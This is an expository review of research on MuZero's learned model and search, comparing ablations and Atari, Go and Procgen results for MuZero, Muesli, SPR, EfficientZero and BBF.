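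Guei and colleagues then measured errors on 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. The final model was generally less accurate on the early games, which fits He and colleagues' findings. But early and late games differ in the positions reached as well as the actions chosen, so this comparison doesn't isolate rare actions. Errors generally grew with the length of the unroll, more slowly in board games than in Atari, and levelled off after about 100 steps in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. For values, Guei and colleagues compared the prediction after unrolling with the network's own estimate from the real observation, so a value that was wrong in the same way both times would count as no error.

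### Whether search corrects the errors

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because planning corrects the errors. The search scores an action by averaging many value estimates from the positions that follow it. If one estimate is too high by 0.3 and another is too low by 0.2, their average is too high by only 0.05.

To see whether this happens, they averaged value estimates over 1, 15 or 30 consecutive steps of real games, as a rough imitation of searches of different depths. In Go, the averages over 15 and 30 steps were much more accurate than single estimates, and the trend was similar in Gomoku. Averaging made no real difference in Pong, where the errors stayed within a limited range but were consistently biased in one direction, so they didn't cancel.

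Guei and colleagues connect this to a theorem that tree search converges on the best action as the number of simulations grows. The theorem also holds for an inaccurate model if the average error for each action shrinks to zero. That condition is strong, and the flawed model in the two-step example fails it because it always undervalues going right twice, so averaging more predictions doesn't reduce the error. Guei and colleagues also computed their averages along moves that the players actually made, whereas a search has to compare those moves with alternatives the players didn't choose.

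A decoded search tree from Gomoku gives some evidence about moves outside real play. The search often continued past the end of a game, and in one branch White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The value estimates still favoured Black. Across 500 games, they stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, which suggests that a latent state can lose much of the board and still keep the information needed to estimate the value.

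The most direct test was to vary the number of simulations and measure how well the agents played. In Go and Gomoku, larger searches kept improving play. Scores in Pong stayed level because the agent was already close to a perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, which Guei and colleagues attribute to accumulated value errors. The evidence that search corrects errors is fairly good in the board games, but in these two Atari games a large enough search appears to amplify them. Standard MuZero uses 50 simulations per move in Atari, far below the point where the decline began.

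### The suggestion that the model mainly improves the features

He and colleagues speculate that the model mainly improves MuZero's representation of values and policies. They contrast MuZero with deep Q-learning, which learns action values without a model, and liken the model's role to model-free planning, in which designers build a network structured like a planning computation but train it only on model-free losses.

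None of their experiments tested this. They did not train an agent without the model's loss or compare the quality of its features. They argue by elimination that because MuZero performs well and its model can improve the policy only a little, the model must be helping in some other way. But small improvements can add up over training, because the search keeps producing new targets for the policy network and each new policy differs only slightly from the last. A model that is accurate near the current policy may be enough for each step, as long as it keeps learning from the new data, even if it could never find the final policy in one large search.

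*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), which introduced MuZero Unplugged, supports the speculation more directly. It compared networks trained on recorded games with no model, with a model unrolled for one step, and with a model unrolled for five. Each network selected actions by their predicted values, looking at most one step ahead. The network with no model and the one-step network performed about equally well, but the five-step network did much better. Since it didn't use the other four steps to choose actions, training on them must have improved the features or the one-step predictions. The policy in these networks learned to imitate the recorded actions instead of the results of a search, so the experiment shows that a model can help in this way but not that this is its main benefit in standard MuZero.

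### How far the results generalise

MuZero's model makes errors on rare actions because its loss covers only sequences the agent has played. This is true of MuZero in general, but the size of the errors may vary between settings. The Cart Pole agents that He and colleagues trained had latent states of eight numbers and stored only 500 games, and a larger network with more varied data might generalise better to rare actions. On the other hand, small deterministic environments with nothing hidden are easier to model in several ways, so the errors might be larger in other environments.

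Liu and colleagues recorded data in Catch, a simple game with a top score of 1, while replacing some of the player's actions with random ones. MuZero Unplugged scored 0.98 with no replacements but 0.40 with half the actions replaced, while their one-step agent still scored 0.92 with half replaced. Deep search appears to lose more performance than one-step planning when the same action can lead to different results. He and colleagues could not have observed this because their environments were deterministic.

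He and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not hold for agents trained with extra model losses. They suggest that training a model to reconstruct observations, or to match the next encoded latent state, may help it generalise when data are scarce, because such losses give it more to learn from. EfficientZero, a MuZero variant built to learn from little data, uses the second kind of loss. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this loss contributed more to its performance than either of its other two changes. But better scores don't show that the model became more accurate for rare actions. Guei and colleagues' Atari agents had both kinds of extra loss, and their decoded screens still drifted from the true ones beyond five steps.

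Later work has mostly used these findings to interpret scores. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extended MuZero so that its search could treat several actions in a row as a single step. With sequences of up to three actions, the agent beat the baseline in 20 of 26 Atari games, but its score in Bank Heist fell from 1,098 to 950. With sequences of up to six, it fell to 907. Huang and colleagues think the dynamics network had trouble learning so many combinations. They cite He and colleagues in support but did not measure the model's errors.

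*Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a more direct test, though on a different kind of model. It compares navigation world models trained with and without counterfactual action sequences, which are alternatives to the recorded actions. Adding them cut one measure of prediction error from 2.80 to 1.14 in a smaller model and from 5.21 to 3.59 in a larger one, and the gains soon levelled off as the number of alternatives grew. This fits the view that missing data on alternative actions cause much of the problem. The remedy is harder to apply to MuZero because its loss is computed from the real rewards of a sequence, so the agent would first have to try the alternatives in the environment.

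## What search contributes to MuZero

MuZero's search can be useful despite its model's errors on rare actions, because the policy prior keeps most of the search on familiar ones. To measure how much the search adds to the agent's score, several groups have removed or shortened it when computing training targets, gathering training data or choosing actions at test time.

### First tests by MuZero's designers

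Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with a model-free version of itself on Ms. Pac-Man. They replaced the training objective with a Q-learning objective and the policy and value outputs with a single output of action values. This agent did not search during training or testing. With the same network size and amount of training as MuZero, it matched the final score of R2D2, a model-free agent that was the best on Atari before MuZero. But it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

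"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" conjectures that search gives the network a stronger learning signal than Q-learning does, because Q-learning's targets are biased and noisy. The paper's comparison with Q-learning can't confirm this, since it removed every use of the model at once, including the loss that shapes the network's features.

In another test on Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero's developers trained it with different numbers of simulations per move and evaluated every network with 50. Even with six simulations, too few to try each of the game's eight actions once, the agent learned an effective policy and improved rapidly. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster and reached much higher scores. A later version of MuZero with an improved planning method performed strongly in Go with only two or four simulations, according to He and colleagues.

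Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the amount of search in fully trained agents. Their Go agent had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, yet with up to 10 seconds it played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches using the true rules of the game. In Atari, the mean score over 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and then declined a little. The agents already scored well with a single simulation, which amounts to letting the policy network choose.

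"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests two reasons why search added less in Atari than in Go. The model may be less accurate in Atari, and by the end of training the policy network may have already learned most of what search could add. In Ms. Pac-Man, search had a visible advantage throughout training over always taking the policy network's most probable action, but the advantage was much smaller than in Go.

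### Five versions of MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues distinguished more carefully between the ways search contributes to MuZero. They used eight tasks. Five were games: Ms. Pac-Man and Hero from Atari, Minipacman (a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man with computer-generated mazes), Sokoban, and 9×9 Go against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard. The other three were simulated control problems, in which the agent had to swing up the Acrobot pendulum, make a cheetah run or make a humanoid stand. Full MuZero ran 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

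Five versions of the agent were each trained ten times on every task. The scores were then rescaled so that an untrained network scored 0 and full MuZero scored 100, which allowed results to be combined across tasks.

| Version | Search for training targets | Actions during training | Actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step deep | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7 |
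| Learn | Full | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5 |
| Data | One step deep | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full | Full search | Policy prior | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full | Full search | Full search | 100 |

One-Step comes closest to a model-free agent, but it still uses a model to compute training targets. The model predicts the reward and next latent state for an action, and the value network evaluates that state. The predicted reward plus the discounted value is an estimate of the action's value. Hamrick and colleagues note that a plain action-value function could provide the same estimate, but One-Step uses the model for it, and the model's loss still trains the encoder. The score of 46.7 therefore doesn't show how MuZero would perform without a model, and the missing 53.3 points don't measure everything the model contributes.

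One-Step also trains the model one step ahead, while all the other versions train it five steps ahead. The gains of Learn and Data over One-Step therefore combine the effects of search and the longer unroll. The effect of the longer unroll could be large, as it was in the MuZero Unplugged experiment on recorded games.

Comparing Learn and Data with Learn+Data avoids this problem, because all three train the model five steps ahead. Adding search for data to Learn raised the median from 68.5 to 90.3, and adding search for targets to Data raised it from 66.7 to 90.3. This is good causal evidence that both uses of search matter during training. It is a little less clear that planning accounts for all of the benefit of using search for data, because MuZero also mixes random noise into the policy prior at the root of its search to encourage exploration. An agent that samples straight from its policy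 network doesn't get that noise.

### Differences between the tasks

The medians hide large differences between tasks. The table lists the tasks from the lowest Learn+Data score to the highest.

| Task | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
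| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |

In Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, MuZero gained more from using search to compute its training targets than from using it to choose its moves during training. The reverse was true in the other five environments. In Sokoban, an agent that used search only to choose its training moves did no better than an untrained network, but in Hero and Minipacman, that kind of agent beat full MuZero.

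Learn+Data trains like full MuZero and differs only in acting without search at test time. Removing that search lowered performance only slightly except in Acrobot, where the median score fell from 620 to 203, and Go, where the share of games won against Pachi fell from 72 to 40 per cent.

Hamrick and colleagues say only these two benefit strongly from test-time search, but the rescaled scores understate the benefit in Sokoban. Full MuZero solved 97 per cent of the puzzles. Learn+Data, which does not search at test time, solved 85 per cent, so it failed five times as often. A wrong push in Sokoban can make a puzzle unsolvable, which probably makes it risky to sample moves from a policy network.

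To test whether the results depended on MuZero's value-equivalent model, Hamrick and colleagues added a loss that trained the model to reconstruct observations, then repeated the Learn, Learn+Data and full versions on five of the tasks. The overall pattern stayed the same. Agents began improving sooner in every task but Humanoid, and the Learn version, which had received no reward in Acrobot, now received some. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the original model was too poor to support learning by search in that version. So a better model made search more useful for training, at least in Acrobot.

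### How much search the training needs

Hamrick and colleagues next varied the search used in training and scored the policy prior without search. They limited the tree to one, two, three or five steps, or left its depth unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations constant. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pac-Man and Acrobot, though even in Sokoban and Go a two-step tree was enough for reasonable performance. Deeper trees hurt in Minipacman, possibly because its ghosts move partly at random and MuZero's deterministic model can predict only one future for each sequence of actions.

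They also simplified how the search picks actions. Below a chosen depth, it stopped balancing values against visit counts and sampled from the policy prior instead. Outside Go, doing this everywhere below the root made no detectable difference. For most of these tasks, then, comparing the first actions and following each with some likely continuations worked as well as building a tree carefully.

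The number of simulations mattered more. Larger searches generally produced better policies, but very large ones lowered performance in many tasks. Two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pac-Man well. Grill and colleagues had found that visit shares are poor policy targets after very few simulations, so for this test Hamrick and colleagues used a target computed from the search's values instead.

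Hamrick and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks may not need model-based reinforcement learning for strong final performance, because model-free methods can provide the benefits of a one-step search. Their suggestion applies to agents with a large, fixed amount of training. They report the same results for a rough measure of learning speed, but they did not test MuZero Reanalyze, the variant designed to learn from less data. A model could still be useful where experience is hard to collect.

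### Changing the search in trained agents

Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents while changing only the search they used at test time. Across seven tasks, excluding Go, full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points more than the same agents without search. Increasing the search to 625 simulations per move put the median score 4.7 points below that of the agents' normal search. More simulations helped slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, hurt in Minipacman and had no clear overall effect elsewhere.

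The most obvious possible reason that search helps so little is that the learned model's errors build up over long predictions. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues gave the search the environment's true simulator and kept the learned policy and value networks. The results were somewhat better, but the median gain over the normal agents was still only about 2 points, whether the search ran 25, 125 or 625 simulations. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Some of that gain came from the simulator tracking when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't work out from the few frames it sees.

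They then replaced the search method with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior, valued each action by the best outcome found below it instead of the average, and chose the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when it used the true simulator.

When breadth-first search uses the true simulator, the value network is the only learned component it relies on, so errors in the learned model can't explain the poor results. Sokoban is the simplest example. It has five actions, so five steps of search evaluate the position after each possible move. An agent that played the move with the highest value did much worse than one that followed the policy prior. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value network makes larger errors on positions that follow unlikely actions.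 It was trained on few such positions, just as the model was trained on few of the action sequences that lead to them.

Part of the collapse may come from always taking the highest value estimate. Suppose four bad moves are each worth 0.2 and a good one is worth 0.5. If the value network overestimates one of the bad moves by 0.4, the agent plays that move. The more unfamiliar positions the search compares, the more chances it has to hit such an error. MuZero's normal search averages its values and visits few unlikely moves, which protects it from errors in the value network as well as errors in the model.

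### Searching in unfamiliar mazes

Search should help most in situations for which the agent has no trained response. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then placing them in new ones. Some of the new mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, and the others used the game's standard hand-made layout, which looks quite different.

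Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations on both kinds of maze, but scores then dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. Even with the simulator, scores levelled off far below what an agent could achieve by training directly on the test mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

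An accurate model can therefore make up for some lack of experience, but the search still depends on policy and value networks trained on the old mazes. Hamrick and colleagues point out that if those networks don't generalise, search won't compensate, and if they do, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model to generalise.

### Why He and colleagues found a larger gap

He and colleagues found that search improved their agents substantially throughout training, which seems to conflict with the small gains at test time here. The two studies share no tasks, but they agree on tasks where the agent has to balance something upright. Without search, the agent lost about two-thirds of its score on Acrobot, the closest match to Cart Pole in Hamrick's set.

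The two teams also measured the gap between the search and the policy network at different times, Hamrick and colleagues at the end of long training runs and He and colleagues from the beginning. During training, the search should perform better than the policy network, because the network is still learning to imitate it. Network size may matter too. He and colleagues used layers of only 16 units for Cart Pole, which may be too few for the network to ever reproduce everything the search finds.

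The two groups also trained the policy network on different targets. Without search, both sampled actions from this network. When MuZero searches, it can sharpen each action's share of the visits before it acts, by raising the shares to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. He and colleagues describe a policy network that learns the unsharpened shares, and they set T to 0.35 in Lunar Lander. At that setting, if the search gives two actions 80 and 20 per cent of its visits, the searching agent takes the second action about 2 per cent of the time. A policy network that has learned the unsharpened shares perfectly takes it 20 per cent of the time. The searching agent would then score better even though the network had learned everything the search found.

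According to the equations in Hamrick et al., their policy networks learned the sharpened shares, so they did not have this handicap. But the handicap can explain only part of the disagreement, because search still helped when He et al. left the shares unsharpened, in Breakout and for the first half of training in Cart Pole. In Breakout, much of the benefit probably came from the value network.

### What a small gain says about the model

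He et al. argue that a small gain from test-time search doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad, because the policy network may already have converged on the best policy. In that case, even a perfect model would add nothing.

The simulator experiment gives this reply some support. If the model's errors had been the main obstacle, replacing the model with the true dynamics should have raised scores a lot, but in most tasks it didn't. In Sokoban, full MuZero already solved 97 per cent of the puzzles, so its score couldn't have risen much.

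The reply doesn't work for Ms. Pac-Man, because the score doubled when the search used the simulator. Even allowing for the simulator's extra information, such a large gain is unlikely if the policy was already close to the best possible. Hamrick and colleagues' agents scored about 45,000 in this game, whereas Schrittwieser and colleagues reported 243,401 for MuZero after longer training. A much better policy therefore existed, but larger searches in the learned model did not find it.

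A policy can also stop improving before it is optimal, because the search rarely tries actions to which the policy gives a low probability. In the two-step example, if training lowered the policy prior for going right from 0.05 to 0.01, the search would need nearly 5,000 simulations instead of nearly 300 before it first tried that move. A 50-simulation search would return the policy's most probable action however accurate the model was.

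This also limits what the simulator experiment can prove, since its search used the same policy prior. A small gain from search there could mean that the policy was already good or that the search rarely explored actions other than those the policy favored. Removing the prior, as in breadth-first search, exposes the value network's errors instead. Direct measurements of prediction error, like those of He and colleagues, are therefore much better evidence about the model's quality than the benefit of search at test time.

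### New levels and new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) found that model-based agents can generalise better than model-free ones, although the maze results might suggest otherwise. They trained each agent on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically, and tested it on levels it had never seen. Their model-free baseline was a Q-learning agent with MuZero's network architecture and method of replaying stored data. They also trained this agent with MuZero's five-step model but without its planning.

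They then added further losses to MuZero's model. A reconstruction loss trained it to reproduce the screen, a contrastive loss to pick out the true future observation from a set of decoys, and a self-predictive loss to match the network's own encoding of the future observation. The table gives average scores over the 16 games, scaled so that 0 is the lowest reference score and 1 is the highest.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
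|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with five-step model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning with five-step model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 |

MuZero beat Q-learning by 0.14 on unseen levels. Training the five-step model without planning accounts for 0.09 of that, and adding planning accounts for the other 0.05. Nearly two-thirds of MuZero's advantage on this benchmark therefore came from the model's effect on the features. This may be an underestimate, because the basic Q-learning agent already trained a one-step model. When both agents used the reconstruction loss, the advantage of planning shrank to 0.03, and the ranges of the individual training runs overlapped.

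MuZero was already ahead of Q-learning on the training levels, and its score fell by more on new levels (0.22, compared with 0.15), so its advantage is not purely one of generalisation. Anand and colleagues do show that the self-supervised losses help with generalisation. Agents with these losses generally did better on new levels than plain MuZero agents that had performed equally well in training. The benefit depended on varied experience. The contrastive loss raised the test score from 0.07 to 0.13 with ten training levels, and from 0.29 to 0.46 with a hundred.

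Results from individual games suggest that planning can hurt performance when the model is poor. In Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 on unseen levels, while Q-learning scored 0.69. Adding the reconstruction loss raised MuZero's score to 0.57. Anand and colleagues attribute such cases to model errors that accumulate during planning. Chaser fits this explanation less well. MuZero scored 0.24 in that game, while the Q-learning agent with a five-step model scored 0.68. The reconstruction loss made MuZero's model much better at predicting the character's position but did not change its score, whereas the contrastive loss raised the score to 0.89.

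This does not contradict Hamrick's finding about search at test time. Anand and colleagues use "planning" to mean acting by search, training on simulated data and computing losses with the model, and they changed all three together. Planning may have helped their agents only during training. Anand and colleagues also say that planning one step ahead may be enough in these games.

Transfer to new tasks was harder. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs different manipulation tasks, and tested them on others. Without practice on the new tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5 per cent of attempts after training on 10 tasks and 17.7 per cent after training on 45, compared with 6.8 and 10.8 per cent for Q-learning. Much of MuZero's skill didn't carry over, since it had succeeded in 97.6 and 77.2 per cent of attempts on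 the training tasks. When the agents then practised on the new tasks, MuZero did better than Q-learning after the 10-task training (94.1 against 80.1 per cent) but not after the 45-task training (76.7 against 78.1 per cent). The reconstruction loss didn't consistently help.

Anand and colleagues suspect that the training data were partly responsible. An agent that practises a fixed set of tasks sees mostly the situations those tasks involve, and its model may be too inaccurate in other situations for the agent to plan for a different goal. A value-equivalent model may also represent mainly the features that matter for the old rewards. They suggest letting the agent explore more widely before training it on particular tasks.

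*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) tested an agent derived from MuZero that first explored without task rewards and then learned particular tasks. The agent outperformed model-free versions built on the same core network, both while exploring and after learning the tasks. Carrying over the dynamics model (with its prediction outputs) and the policy prior contributed most to transfer. Transfer was weaker when the environment changed between exploration and the tasks.

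## Muesli and other Atari agents that keep the model loss but not the search

Hamrick and colleagues found that search helps MuZero mainly during training. Hessel and colleagues designed Muesli to do without deep search even in training. Muesli also acts without search, so its model is used only to shape the features through its loss and to help produce training targets through a one-step look-ahead.

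### One step of look-ahead

Muesli's model takes its latent state from a hidden layer of the policy network. As in MuZero, it learns to predict rewards, values and policies over five steps, and the loss on these predictions also trains the shared encoder.

The model's other job is to estimate how good each action is:

$$\hat q(s,a) = \hat r_1(s,a) + \gamma\, \hat v_1(s,a)$$

Here r̂₁ is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, and v̂₁ is the predicted value of the state that follows. Subtracting the estimated value of s gives the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour there. Muesli then builds a target for the policy network:

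$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{adv}(s,a), -1, 1)\big)}{z(s)}$$

In this formula, π_old is a slowly updated copy of the policy network and z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Muesli divides the advantages by their typical size, so that the same limits suit games with very different scores, and then clips them to between −1 and 1. Before the division by z, an action's old probability is therefore multiplied by between 0.37 and 2.72. Hessel and colleagues proved that the target can never move more than about 46 per cent of the total probability from some actions to others, which limits the damage a badly wrong prediction can do in one update.

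The policy loss pulls the network towards this target. It also contains an ordinary policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than expected. Those returns combine several steps of real rewards with the model's action values.

The two-step example shows what Muesli gives up by looking only one step ahead. With an accurate model, a search over whole sequences finds that going right twice earns a reward of 5. A one-step look-ahead calculates the value of each first move as if the agent then followed its current policy. Going right is therefore worth 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and going left 0.95, so the update makes going right less likely. Muesli can still find the better route, but it needs many updates, and the agent must keep going right often enough to learn from it. On the rare occasions when the agent has already gone right once, a second right is worth 5 and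 a left 0, so the policy shifts towards right there. Once the probability of that second move passes 0.2, going right at the first step is worth more than 1, and updates start to make that move more likely.

### Muesli's scores on Atari

Hessel and colleagues trained Muesli on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each, using a network like MuZero's and drawing the same share of training data from stored games. Muesli's median human-normalised score was 1,041 per cent, and the published median for MuZero Reanalyze was 1,047 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100 per cent. Each median comes from two training runs and has a standard error of 40 points, so the two are indistinguishable.

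The mean scores are further apart, at 2,524 per cent for Muesli and 2,971 per cent for MuZero. Each agent beats the other by a wide margin in some games. MuZero scored 918,628 in Asterix and Muesli scored 316,210, but in Amidar Muesli scored 21,653 and MuZero only 1,061. Two runs are too few to tell which of these gaps are real. In Chopper Command, MuZero's average of 494,578 has a standard error of 488,588. An agent clearly doesn't need deep search to match MuZero's median score, but deep search could still matter in particular games.

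Muesli's score also depended heavily on scale. With a smaller network and less replay of stored games, its median was 562 per cent. With the large network, its median was 755 per cent when stored games made up 80 per cent of each training batch, and 1,041 per cent when they made up 95 per cent.

With the smaller network, Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent that used tree search both to act and to compute its policy targets. It did worse than Muesli but improved when they limited the depth of its search. They suggest that a small network's model may be too inaccurate for deep search. The games were also partly random, since the environment repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose. Hessel and colleagues argue that models like MuZero's are unsuitable for planning long action sequences in random environments, because the best later action depends on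 what has happened by then. A one-step look-ahead avoids this problem, which may have helped Muesli.

### Whether Muesli's model is only an auxiliary signal

Two of the ablations show that the model's loss improves learning in ways that don't depend on using its predictions directly. When Hessel and colleagues trained the model for one step instead of five, the median score fell. Muesli looks only one step ahead, so the other four must have helped indirectly, as they did in the MuZero Unplugged experiment on recorded games. The score fell even further when they stopped training the model to predict the policy at future steps, although the look-ahead doesn't use those predictions.

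But the model's loss can't explain all of Muesli's score. The comparison agents, including standard policy gradients and the widely used model-free method PPO, also trained a MuZero-like model, and Muesli's median was substantially higher than theirs. They updated the policy differently from Muesli. Most of them also lacked the loss on future policies, which accounts for some of the gap, but MPO had that loss and still scored well below Muesli.

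In another ablation, which tested the model's predictions more directly, Hessel and colleagues replaced the model's action values in the return estimates with model-free state values, and the score fell. This suggests that Muesli benefits from the predictions themselves, so its model is not purely an auxiliary signal. The evidence is not very strong, though, because the change also required a different formula for combining rewards and values, and it left the model's action values in the clipped target. The experiment therefore doesn't show how Muesli would perform if all of its targets were model-free.

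Whether Muesli's look-ahead needs a model is also debatable. When Hessel and colleagues had the network predict each action's value directly, instead of a reward and a next value, the score was about the same. A model-free agent such as a Q-learner also predicts action values, as Hamrick and colleagues pointed out when discussing their One-Step version of MuZero. Muesli uses its model's predictions, but it gets little from them that a good action-value function couldn't provide.

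Those predictions were not enough on their own to train the policy. When the policy learned only from the one-step action values, without multi-step returns from real play, its score fell sharply.

The look-ahead also didn't help Muesli choose its actions. Sampling from the clipped target, which includes the look-ahead, worked about as well as sampling from the policy network. Choosing actions by their estimated values alone worked much worse. Hamrick and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they ignored MuZero's policy prior, and they attributed it to errors in the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. Hessel and colleagues offer a different explanation. When an agent can't see everything that matters, the best policy may need to mix several actions in fixed proportions, and equal action values don't determine those proportions.

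### Where search still helped

Go is harder to play without search. Hessel and colleagues trained Muesli on 9×9 Go by self-play for five billion frames. It won about 75 per cent of its games against Pachi, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. The researchers knew of no earlier system that had done this well from self-play alone without deep search.

An agent that searched with 150 simulations per move during both training and play did even better than Muesli. Adding search to a trained Muesli only for evaluation closed part of the gap, so a model trained without deep search was good enough to make search useful, with help from the policy and value networks. The remaining gap is consistent with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search in Go also improves training.

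### SPR: a model used only as a loss

Muesli uses its model in two ways, so its results don't isolate the effect of the model loss. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) tests that effect more directly with an agent called SPR. SPR is Rainbow, a model-free agent that learns action values by Q-learning, with an added model that predicts future latent states. The model doesn't predict rewards or values, and the agent never uses the model's predictions to act or to compute Q-learning targets.

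During training, SPR encodes a real observation as a latent state z and unrolls its dynamics function g for five steps, as MuZero does. It compares each predicted state with the encoding of the observation that actually followed:

$$\hat z_{t+k+1} = g(\hat z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}), \qquad L_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\big(\hat y_{t+k},\, \tilde y_{t+k}\big)$$

Here ŷ and ỹ are compressed versions of the predicted and the real latent states. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. SPR adds twice this loss to the Q-learning loss, and the combined gradient trains the encoder.

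A network could make such predictions trivially correct by giving every screen the same latent state. SPR guards against this by blocking the gradient through the encoding of the real future observation. When Schwarzer and colleagues let the gradient through, the median score fell from 0.415 to 0.278.

These scores come from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only 100,000 steps of play per game. That is about two hours, the same practice time the human testers had. Scores are again human-normalised, with 1 as the human level. All the agents in the table trained on randomly shifted and recoloured screens, a common way to get more out of limited data.

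| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow without the prediction loss | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| SPR without prediction over time | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| SPR, one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| SPR, five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |

The comparison between Rainbow and full SPR is the clearest evidence on Atari that a model can help an agent even if all it does is shape the agent's features. Adding SPR's model loss raised the mean score by nearly half. As in Muesli, the benefit depended on predicting several steps ahead. With one step or none, the median score was lower than without the loss. Predicting more than five steps ahead brought further gains in only some of the games.

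Schwarzer and colleagues left planning with this model to future work. They were unsure whether a planner like MuZero could work with so little data, and whether a loss like theirs would help it.

### EfficientZero: a similar loss with search

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested their own implementation of MuZero on Atari 100k. Its mean human-normalized score was 0.562 and its median was 0.227, both below SPR's. They argued that rewards, values and search results give the model too little to learn from when data are scarce. Their modified MuZero, EfficientZero, reached a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090. It was the first agent to beat the human level on both measures with two hours of play.

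EfficientZero keeps MuZero's search and makes three changes. It adds a consistency loss between predicted and encoded latent states, which Ye and colleagues describe as very similar to SPR's. The model also predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step, because it is easier to predict that a Pong player will miss the ball than to predict the exact frame. Finally, when EfficientZero learns from old games, it uses fewer of the recorded rewards and runs a new search with the current policy to estimate the value of what follows.

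| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the new search on old games | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| Without the total-reward prediction | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Without the consistency loss, the agent still searched at every move, but its median score was below that of SPR, which doesn't search. With this little data, search was of limited use without an extra loss to train the model.

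This result doesn't show whether the loss helped by improving the features or by making the model good enough to search. Ye and colleagues provide some evidence for the second. They froze trained networks and fitted decoders to turn latent states back into screens. States straight from the encoder could be decoded well whether or not the network had trained with the consistency loss, but states predicted by the model could be decoded only if it had. The loss seems to have changed the predicted states most, which are the ones the search depends on. But a latent state can hold enough information to redraw the screen and still be poorly organised for learning values, so the loss may have improved the encoder's features as well.

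To separate the two effects, researchers would need to remove EfficientZero's search but keep its consistency loss. Ye and colleagues don't report that ablation. SPR is the nearest equivalent, but it also differs from EfficientZero in its learning algorithm.

### Comparing the agents at equal data

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, showed that an agent can match EfficientZero's overall performance without search. Their agent, BBF, builds on SR-SPR, a version of SPR that periodically resets parts of the network so that it can train many more times on the same data. BBF adds a much larger network and stronger resets. After each reset, it also gradually shortens the multi-step returns and raises the discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight. It still chooses actions by their Q-values and uses SPR's model only to compute a training loss.

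The table gives scores on the same 26 games after 100,000 steps. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of all runs, so a few extreme games affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean.

| Agent | Uses search | Runs per game | Interquartile mean | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | No | 100 | 0.337 | 0.396 | 0.616 |
| SR-SPR | No | 30 | 0.631 | 0.685 | 1.272 |
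| EfficientZero | Yes | 3 | 1.020 | 1.116 | 1.945 |
| BBF | No | 50 | 1.045 | 0.917 | 2.247 |

SPR's mean is lower here than in its original paper, which averaged ten runs per game instead of 100. EfficientZero's results are even more subject to chance because they come from only three runs per game.

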